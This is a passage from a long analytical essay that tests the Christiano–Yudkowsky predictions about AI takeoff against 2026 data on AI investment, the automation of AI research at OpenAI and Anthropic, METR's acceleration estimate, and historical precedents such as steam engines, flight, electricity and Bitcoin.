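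| Warning sign: from $100 billion of research ever to $1 trillion in one year | Capital spending up 77%; OpenAI's computing bill up about threefold and Anthropic's about fourfold | Has not happened |

Christiano was right that spending would rise, and so far it has risen the way he predicted, over several years and before any AI system carried out a pivotal act. However, the industry's spending on research is still only a tenth of his lower figure of $1 trillion a year. Many people think AI has already attracted the trillions he predicted because they count data centres, most of which serve purposes other than making AI more capable.

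He also said that when "things get crazy", Google would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and companies would be bidding up the price of everything that goes into computers. Alphabet's planned capital spending is now close to $200 billion, but that covers all of the company's data centres, so it doesn't meet his description.

Yudkowsky's scenario of a company's board going all in with $100 million has held up less well. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs alone and about $5 billion on research compute. He could reply that the sum was only an illustration and that the same thing could happen with $100 billion. But the scenario becomes less plausible as the sum grows, because fewer companies could raise it and more of them would already be spending heavily.

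Christiano described trillions of dollars in AI investment, financed mostly by hopes of future profit. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment in AI would grow rapidly mainly if AI found a way to make huge profits that regulators couldn't block, as Bitcoin had. The evidence favours Christiano on this point. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, not customers, have paid for most of what the AI developers spend. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $20.92 billion. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the filing by the AI writer Zvi, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

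Yudkowsky had a point about regulation, because AI developers have earned their money largely in a lightly regulated field. He had said that if he were to bet on a sudden jump in AI income, he would choose something like Codex because its field is lightly regulated. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion, so its research no longer depends only on investors' hopes.

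### The share of world output

ClawdBytes estimates AI capital spending at nearly 1% of world output and 3% of American output. These shares are large for a single technology, and they matter here because Christiano had given 1% a particular meaning.

In a comment under the second transcript, he described how a fast takeoff might happen under his own model. He still expected AI systems to overtake human researchers gradually, but total human investment in AI research might never have risen above 1%, so AI companies would be only 1% of the economy when takeoff came. Google was then about 1% of the American economy, and he thought that in a slower takeoff it and its peers would be more like 10–20%.

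Capital spending has nearly reached 1%, but Christiano's figure was for investment in research, which at $100–150 billion is only about 0.1% to 0.15% of world output. If AI systems took over AI research at today's level of spending, that would be well within the conditions he associated with a fast takeoff. He would still have been right that a great deal of investment came first, but a world that spends a thousandth of its output on AI research has far more room to increase that spending than one that spends a tenth.

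That room could close quickly. If research spending keeps tripling each year, it will pass 1% of world output in about two years.

### Could spending still jump?

Another tenfold increase in the industry's capital spending would bring it to about a tenth of world output and, at 70% growth a year, would take more than four years. According to a similar calculation in ClawdBytes' summary, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from $1 trillion in 2027 to keep quadrupling the frontier developers' computing power each year. Spending would then exceed $8 trillion a year by 2030, or roughly 8% of today's world output.

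Financing is already getting tighter for the largest builders. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would need savings, loans or new investors to keep building. Cunningham and colleagues also list electric power among the things that may limit further growth in computing. The industry can still grow under these limits, but they make a sudden multiplication of total spending very unlikely.

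Research spending has much more room to grow, because developers can take a larger share of chips that already exist. Suppose it rose tenfold in one year, from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under the earlier rule, each doubling of total spending adds one point. If annual spending has long been tripling, total spending triples each year too, which adds about 1.6 points. The tenfold rise would add about 2.9 points, a little under two years of ordinary progress.

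On that rule, even a very sharp increase in spending would produce a smaller break from the trend than AlphaGo did, because the trend is already so steep. If growth in research spending fell to 70% a year, progress would settle at about 0.8 points a year, half the present pace, even though spending would still be rising.

A single company can add computing power faster than the industry as a whole, because it can rent what others have built. ClawdBytes reports that Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI had built to compete with it, and part of a second one. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. In the third quarter Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year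 on all its computing, so this contract could nearly double its bill.

This kind of growth can't last either. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver. At fourfold growth a year, Anthropic would reach that level in about eight months. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the company as its test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Chip supply may be a tighter limit, although it is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

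Customers also compete with researchers for those chips. The Epoch Brief estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold. A developer could move all its computing from customers to research, but the gain would be limited. Anthropic, for example, already devotes two thirds of its computing to training, research and internal use, so giving up all its customers would increase that amount by only about half.

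The largest reserve of compute is inside the research budget. If final training runs take only about a tenth of research compute, a developer that finds a promising new method could put roughly ten times as much into a final run without raising any money, by cancelling a year's experiments. Yudkowsky's scenario of a system that begins to rebuild itself involves the same tenfold increase. He may have been wrong about how much money developers would already be spending, but a leading developer today could still make that increase. However, it would lose the experiments it uses to find out whether the new method works.

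## How much effort goes into automating AI research, and how far has it got?

Total research spending doesn't show how much goes into automation. Testing the stricter version of the effort prediction therefore requires separate evidence of what developers put into automating AI research and whether they began well before they succeeded. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

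### Stated aims and dates

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have systems that could do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. The Information, which reported the prediction, noted that companies like OpenAI had long wanted an AI that could improve itself.

In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI claimed, based on its own measurements, to have met the first target. By "research intern" it means a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The automated researcher planned for 2028 is more ambitious, since according to Fortune (2026) it could set its own research questions. But OpenAI says it would still work under human supervision, so meeting the 2028 target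 would not necessarily mean that people had stopped doing AI research.

In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It expects that, with enough computing power, this trend will lead to a system that designs its own successor, but it gives no deadline and calls that outcome "not inevitable". The Decoder reports that Anthropic was also pushing for the option of a verifiable global pause in development.

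### Agents at work inside the laboratories

Most of this automation uses *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing whatever fails. OpenAI measures their use in agent-workdays of eight running hours each. Until June 2026, its research staff worked more hours than their agents. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

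The 3.1 agent-workdays are about 25 hours of running time, so each researcher has the equivalent of roughly one agent running day and night, rather than three artificial colleagues. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who maintain the computers.

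By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research staff was using more than $600 of AI output a day, at the prices the company charges outside developers. Those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000.

These two numbers give a minimum for the total. In a group of 1,000 staff, the heaviest 100 users would together consume at least $700,000 a day and the next 400 at least $240,000, or about $235 million over 250 working days. For a hypothetical research staff of 4,000, the minimum would be a little under $1 billion a year, compared with the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to computing for 2026. The true total could be several times the minimum, although running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers. So agents could still be a small part of the research budget, even though the typical researcher now uses them every day.

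Anthropic publishes a different count. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. If that many ran around the clock, they would work the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Nobody can convert this into human labour without knowing what each agent accomplished. The count does show that Anthropic had committed a lot of computing power to automation while people were still directing the work.

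### A by-product of coding tools, or an aim in itself?

Some of this effort would exist even if nobody wanted to automate AI research. Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent that writes software, in February 2025 and sells it to programmers generally. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code's share of all public commits (saved sets of changes to a program) on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, at 4.5%, or 2.6 million a week.

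Anthropic's own engineers use the same tool. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) in January that Claude did essentially all the tedious work, which left him free to think about what to build next. He also used it for project management, such as messaging colleagues who hadn't updated a shared spreadsheet.

This fits Christiano's argument that weaker systems would attract money because they are profitable. Commercial demand could have taken the automation of coding in AI research quite far without anyone making it a goal.

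OpenAI sorted the work of its researchers' agents using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the results. In January 2026, most of the agents' output was code for research and for the systems that support it. By August they were producing more of this code, and also giving more technical help and doing more monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output.

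Monitoring a training run is of little use to an ordinary software company, so this part of the effort looks like a research aim in itself. So does OpenAI's stated goal of building an automated researcher, which it says it is pursuing partly because such a system could also work on AI safety. Outsiders can't put a dollar figure on either, because the companies don't publish how they divide their research spending.

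### How much of the work AI does

The most widely quoted result is the share of code that AI writes. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into its main codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code was released. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's engineers were also shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, because code is only one part of research. Programmers call the general rule *Amdahl's law*. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

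1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose writing code takes 40% of researchers' time and becomes eight times faster. The whole job then gets only about 1.5 times faster. Even if coding became instantaneous, the job would get less than 1.7 times faster, since the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. Anthropic says it has run into this limit, because Claude now produces code so quickly that people's ability to review it has become the constraint.

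Anthropic designed its R&D Automation Index to cover more than code. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task with no human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, AI completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

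Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. These figures come from an index, one of three measurements of the pace of AI development that Anthropic proposed in September (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

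The ratings warrant some caution because Anthropic's own models made them from internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model that gives Claude too much credit would inflate both figures, so the rise since February is more believable than the 26%. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude leads a task and a person then spends a day checking the result, the task counts as led by AI even though little time was saved.

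OpenAI used an AI classifier to measure how often its agents succeeded in sessions where it could establish the outcome. It grouped the sessions by how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

This result is in some tension with the announcement of a research intern. OpenAI's definition includes tasks that would take a person a few days, yet even among successful tasks of half a day to a day, its agents completed fewer than half without help. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome it couldn't determine. The definition does allow for human direction, and a single intervention could be as small as answering a question.

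### Time horizons

The best-known outside measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. According to Understanding AI, METR hired programmers to do the tasks and timed them. One task was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by rewriting part of it for graphics chips, which took people about eight hours.

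METR then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. It was about two seconds of human working time for GPT-2, from 2019, and around three hours for GPT-5, from 2025. The 80% horizon, read from the same curve, is always much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes it as the more useful number for deciding how much unchecked work to give an agent.

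METR says its measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model succeeds at most of the tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. The estimate then depends on a handful of the longest tasks, or on extending the curve beyond them. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in May it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

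Time horizons can therefore no longer show how fast the best models are improving. They have also always been an indirect measure of automated research. METR chose software tasks with clear criteria for success, so an agent can check its own work, but a researcher has no such check when deciding which of several disappointing experiments to continue.

### Checks on the claims

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on that harder kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

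Two cases is a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But the result agrees with OpenAI's data, in which agents did a lot of building and very little planning. Both suggest that in mid-2026 AI was much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research or judging whether the answer was good.

The companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them, but the answers are the weakest evidence. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

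METR gave the polls very little weight because employees put little effort into answering them and an individual employee's gain does not equal the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the sample size and Anthropic's framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

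Anthropic's own conclusion was far more modest than the polls. In August it said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, likewise found no sustained doubling of the company's pace due to AI.

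METR made the most thorough outside check soon afterwards, with staff working inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

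In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 this number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

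When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the measured acceleration is probably not real.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but stressed how uncertain this was. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR's central estimate is compatible with Anthropic's September finding that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace, though 1.8 is close enough to 2 that the difference matters little.

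There are good reasons to think the figure is too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two from METR: the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make recent progress look more exceptional than it is. METR also thought its estimate might be too low for the future, because automating more kinds of research task could speed progress further.

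Outsiders also can't reproduce the result, because it depends partly on models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and has not released. Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. According to Infobae, the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's estimate was higher because it included the newer models.

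Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

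His reasoning is plausible, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. There is some reason to trust that judgement, because METR has shown independence by disagreeing with Anthropic in public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

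METR's assessment is a single study of one company. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly and OpenAI has promised to keep reporting its progress, so for now the figures that could show a trend come from the companies themselves.

### Has AI research been fully automated?

AI research is not yet fully automated at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's index shows no work at AL5, and the staff METR interviewed said that AI contributed to research mainly as an assistant. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

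Cunningham and colleagues call research *automatable* once AI can make improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company might reach that point and still keep its researchers, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly, so the amount of work AI does could understate what it can do. At present, AI's limited role in research seems to reflect its limited ability, since Kirgis and colleagues found that agents failed at open-ended research even when people left the whole job to them.

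But partial automation has clearly arrived. OpenAI announced its programme in autumn 2025, when Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research. Both companies were running agents on a very large scale by August 2026, and AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic substantially since then. The effort and the results have grown together, and heavy investment has come before full automation, though we don't yet know how long before.

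### When might full automation come?

Those who expect AI research to be automated soon can point to the speed of recent change. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that the current speed-up of about two times came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Anthropic's index can be used to illustrate this kind of extrapolation. Between February and August 2026, the odds that Claude led a given piece of work rose about 35-fold, from roughly 1:99 to roughly 1:3. Another 35-fold rise by February 2027 would take Claude's share above 90%.

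This calculation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the earlier work, which is the main point in dispute. It also predicts when Claude will lead nearly all of the work, with people still supervising, so it could be right even if full automation does not follow. But people who expect quick automation have some support from METR, which saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

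The forecasters who expected less acceleration have also done badly so far in 2026. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 discussions and now works at METR, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

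The case for a longer wait rests on the research tasks AI does worst. By Amdahl's law, if people must still do 10% of the work at their present speed, research can go at most ten times faster, however good AI becomes at the other 90%. If they must do 30%, the limit is about 3.3 times. OpenAI says of its own data that as automation proceeds, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and that a shortage of computing power may also matter more.

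The evidence above makes it fairly clear which tasks these are. Agents do hardly any high-level planning at OpenAI, and the researchers in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected the agents' conclusions. The measures that have risen fastest, such as benchmark scores and time horizons, mostly cover work with a clear right answer. Developers can train AI on such work cheaply because a computer can mark the results. Judging whether a research direction is promising may take months of experiments, which gives developers much less to train on. If this judgement improves slowly, the share of research that AI leads could rise quickly and then stall well short of full automation.

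Faster measured progress may also be temporary. The forecast in *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, starts from the finding that time horizons had been growing much faster than the earlier estimate of about 3.3-fold a year. It attributes part of the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could expand this quickly while it used little of their computing power, but once it takes up a sizable fraction, its use of computing power can't keep growing faster than the total. The forecast therefore predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027. Even with this slowdown, its median estimate for AGI is only about three years away, around 2029.

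METR's November findings are some evidence against an early slowdown, at least at Anthropic, but they aren't conclusive, because METR mainly measured the kind of task on which both sides expect rapid progress. A better test would be the share of important technical advances that AI produces by itself, which Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish. They also calculate that AI's contribution to its own improvement, though growing, is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration without growth in other inputs.

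OpenAI's target of March 2028 falls between these views, but it is a company's goal, and the system it describes would still have human supervisors. The date of full automation also affects how strongly recent events support the effort prediction. If it comes in 2027, that will be only about two years after OpenAI announced its programme, and perhaps a year after agents began to work more hours than its researchers, which would barely count as heavy spending "for years". If it comes in the 2030s, the investment will have come long before it. Counting commercial coding tools lengthens the interval in either case, since programmers were already using OpenAI's Codex in 2021, but hardly any of the money behind such tools then was meant to automate AI research.

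## Did earlier technologies with large effects have cruder predecessors?

Coding tools earned money years before AI could take on much research. This fits a familiar pattern in the history of technology, in which people pay for a crude version, the income helps fund a better one that more people buy, and the technology eventually changes the economy. Those who expect heavy investment in AI to come before it can automate AI research or act decisively think AI will develop the same way.

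Christiano said AI would be like early computers, aeroplanes, cars, trains, factories, solar panels or genome sequencing, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to expect something like nuclear weapons (Christiano and colleagues). Yudkowsky answered that he could as easily point to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Cotra said each man thought the history of technology supported his view.

This question is hard to answer partly because almost any technology has some ancestor. Yudkowsky guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, someone could look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. For the purposes of the argument, an ancestor should therefore count as a cruder predecessor only if people were already using it and it already had some effect. For the effort prediction, it also matters whether people invested heavily before the large effect or only after seeing it.

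### Steam engines

Thomas Savery developed the first working steam pump between 1695 and 1702. It filled a vessel with steam and cooled it, so that air pressure pushed water up into the vessel. Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann report in *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800* that the pump could raise water by suction only about 20 feet, and that it burned a lot of fuel because every stroke needed fresh steam in a cold vessel. Thomas Newcomen's engine, from the early 1710s, used air pressure to push down a piston, which worked a pump through a beam and long rods. The engine made it possible to drain deep mines.

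Nuvolari and colleagues count 97 Newcomen steam engines built in Britain up to 1733, even though the patent holders charged royalties of up to £350 a year, and another 442 built between 1734 and 1774. James Watt then reduced fuel use by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder stayed hot. The cruder Newcomen engine still outsold his from 1775 to 1800, when British customers bought 616 Newcomen engines and 479 from Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton.

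According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), Newcomen's early engines burned so much coal that they made sense only at coal mines, which could feed them pieces too small to sell. Cornish tin mines were an exception and installed them from the 1720s. Without flooded mines, hardly anybody would have had a reason to buy the engine or improve it.

The table below shows how much coal an engine burned to deliver one horsepower for one hour. The first three figures are from Merchants and Mechanics, and the rest are from Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. Crafts' paper has "per year", which must be an error for "per hour".

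| Engine | Period | Coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early Newcomen | 1710s onwards | 45 lb |
| Newcomen, after small improvements | by the 1760s | 30 lb |
| Newcomen, as refined by John Smeaton | 1769–1772 | 17.6 lb |
| Watt | from the 1770s | 12.5 lb |
| High pressure | mid-19th century | 5 lb |
| Very high pressure | early 20th century | 2 lb |

Smeaton's measurements support the second figure. According to *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*, he calculated in 1769 that fifteen engines at Newcastle did an average of 5.59 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal. If a bushel weighed about 84 pounds, they burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. The best of the fifteen did more than twice as much work per bushel as the worst. Smeaton then refined the design part by part, and Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, reports that one of his engines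 did 9.1 million foot-pounds per bushel, compared with 4.6 million for the engine it replaced.

Whether Watt's engine was a jump depends on which engines it is compared with. For the same work, the ordinary engines of 1769 burned 2.4 times as much coal as Watt's, while Smeaton's, which used a design about sixty years old, burned only 1.4 times as much. From Newcomen to the early 20th century, the coal needed for a given amount of work fell about 22-fold, halving roughly every 40 years.

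The effect on the national economy took much longer to appear. Crafts measures it by *growth accounting*, which divides growth in output per worker among its causes. In simplified form, the contribution of steam in a given period is

*s* × *k* + *w* × *a*

Here *k* is the growth rate of steam capital per worker and *s* is the share of national income that goes to that capital. The second term captures the effect of cheaper steam power, where *a* is the yearly fall in its real cost and *w* is its weight in the economy. One horsepower of steam cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, in constant prices. Britain had 9.659 million horsepower in 1910, so the saving was about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Over forty years this added only about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

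In 1830, about 60 years after Watt's patent, steam had only just caught up with water power in Britain, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), dates the peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt. The reasons for the delay were mostly technical. Watt's engines worked at low pressure, and high-pressure engines weren't profitable in textile mills until the 1840s, when manufacturers had a better boiler.

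Investment in steam became large at about the same time as steam's effect on the economy. The first major railway opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital in British railways equalled 30% of GDP. Steam made its largest contribution to growth between about 1850 and 1875. But most of that money bought track, locomotives and engines to use, much as AI companies buy data centres to serve customers. Spending on making engines better, which resembles capability investment, was much smaller. Crafts says it grew mainly after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel.

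Steam strongly supports the claim that technologies with large effects have cruder predecessors, since people paid for crude engines for more than a century. It gives much less support to the idea that people spend heavily on improving a technology long before it has large effects.

### Powered flight

Powered aeroplanes came after gliders that nobody paid to travel in. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. The brothers Wilbur and Orville Wright built gliders in 1900, 1901 and 1902 and tested wing shapes in a small wind tunnel. On December 17, 1903 they flew their first powered aeroplane, the Wright Flyer, four times. The longest flight lasted 59 seconds.

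In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky used the Wright Flyer as a counterexample, saying that the Wrights had built prototypes before it, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He's right that the Flyer had no cruder predecessor in the strict sense, because the gliders were experiments and not products. Christiano treats the Flyer itself as the crude version. He answered in the second conversation that someone had to make it much better before it was important, that flight became more like an industry as this happened, and that this was closely related to why so few people had worked on it.

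The later dates mostly favour Christiano. Aeroplanes had little practical importance until the First World War, when the warring countries built more than 100,000. Airlines relied heavily on mail contracts and subsidies for years afterwards, until aircraft such as the Douglas DC-3, introduced in 1936, could make money from passengers alone. So heavy investment came about a decade after the first flight and about two decades before passenger flight paid for itself. Of the cases here, this one fits the effort prediction best.

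But heavy investment came after the first flight. The Wrights paid for their work with income from their bicycle business, while Samuel Langley, an American scientist with $50,000 from the War Department, failed twice in late 1903 to get a piloted aeroplane into the air. Yudkowsky compared the Flyer with all spending on improving travelling machines. That spending was large, but it went mostly to railways, ships and cars, and hardly any went to the line of work that produced the aeroplane.

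If the decisive step in AI is like aeroplanes becoming good enough for transport, investors will have had years to respond to worse versions. But they may not have invested in the right thing at all if that step is like the first aeroplane flight, and the first system over the threshold can already change who controls events. The first successful aeroplane was almost useless, which gave everyone else time to catch up.

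### Electricity and computing

Electricity took about 40 years to have a large effect. Crafts, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, dates the first commercial generating stations to the early 1880s and the major boost in American growth to the 1920s. Factories gained most when their owners redesigned them around electric power, which took longer than replacing a steam engine with a motor.

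Companies could buy computers from the early 1950s, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) concludes from a comparison with electricity and steam that computing and telecommunications were already making a relatively large contribution before 1995. He thinks the real puzzle is why economists had expected more from them sooner.

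According to a later paper by Crafts, information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to British growth in any period. That comes to about 11% more output per worker over 16 years. Part of the difference arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but Crafts estimates that this raises the American figure by less than 0.2 points a year.

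Investment in computing was also large by then. Its share of American capital in the 1980s was about the same as the combined share of steam engines and railways in Britain between 1850 and 1875. However, growth accounting makes some of this agreement inevitable. The first term in the formula is the growth of the technology's capital, so it stays small until people have invested a lot. The effects of a cheap invention, however large, would have to appear in the second term or in the unexplained part of growth. Crafts' estimates are therefore better evidence about how long effects take than about whether investment has to come first.

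The delays seem to be getting shorter, from about 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity and perhaps 25 for computing. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the last figure is rough because Crafts' estimates for computing start in 1974. But if the trend is real, the long delays for older technologies are only weak evidence for the effort prediction. A technology that goes from crude to important in five years may still have a cruder predecessor, but investors will have much less time to respond to it.

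### Amazon, Bitcoin and the choice of unit

Yudkowsky gave two business examples to support his objection that precursors can have most of a technology but little of its effect. He asked which earlier company had 95% of the ideas of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. He also asked for a cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He said he could think of many cases without such a precursor but had trouble thinking of a clear case with one.

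He also gave an example from AI. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second version was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. He thought neither had much effect on the world, because the slow part of producing a medicine is getting permission to sell it.

The Amazon and Bitcoin examples are hard to dispute as he stated them. Other shops sold books online before Amazon opened in 1995, and none of them is now worth close to a tenth as much. But this is partly because customers and investors in online shopping tend to gather around one winner, so a rival with nearly the same ideas can end up with almost nothing even if the industry grows steadily. Amazon's own early business was also a cruder predecessor, with sales of only about $16 million in 1996.

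Bitcoin, which started in 2009, is a better test because it had predecessors. David Chaum's company DigiCash sold electronic money in the 1990s and went bankrupt in 1998. A more successful service, e-gold, started in 1996 and let customers pay each other outside the banks with claims on stored gold. By 2006 it was handling roughly $2 billion of payments a year, far more than Bitcoin handled in its first two years.

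Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from e-gold. He said that a version 10% better would not have been enough, because e-gold was already illegal, so somebody had to figure out Bitcoin. American prosecutors charged e-gold's owners in 2007, whereas Bitcoin has no central operator to charge. The example supports his point, because this one new feature decided whether the idea could grow large. But the threshold was legal, and Bitcoin still took years to become important after crossing it.

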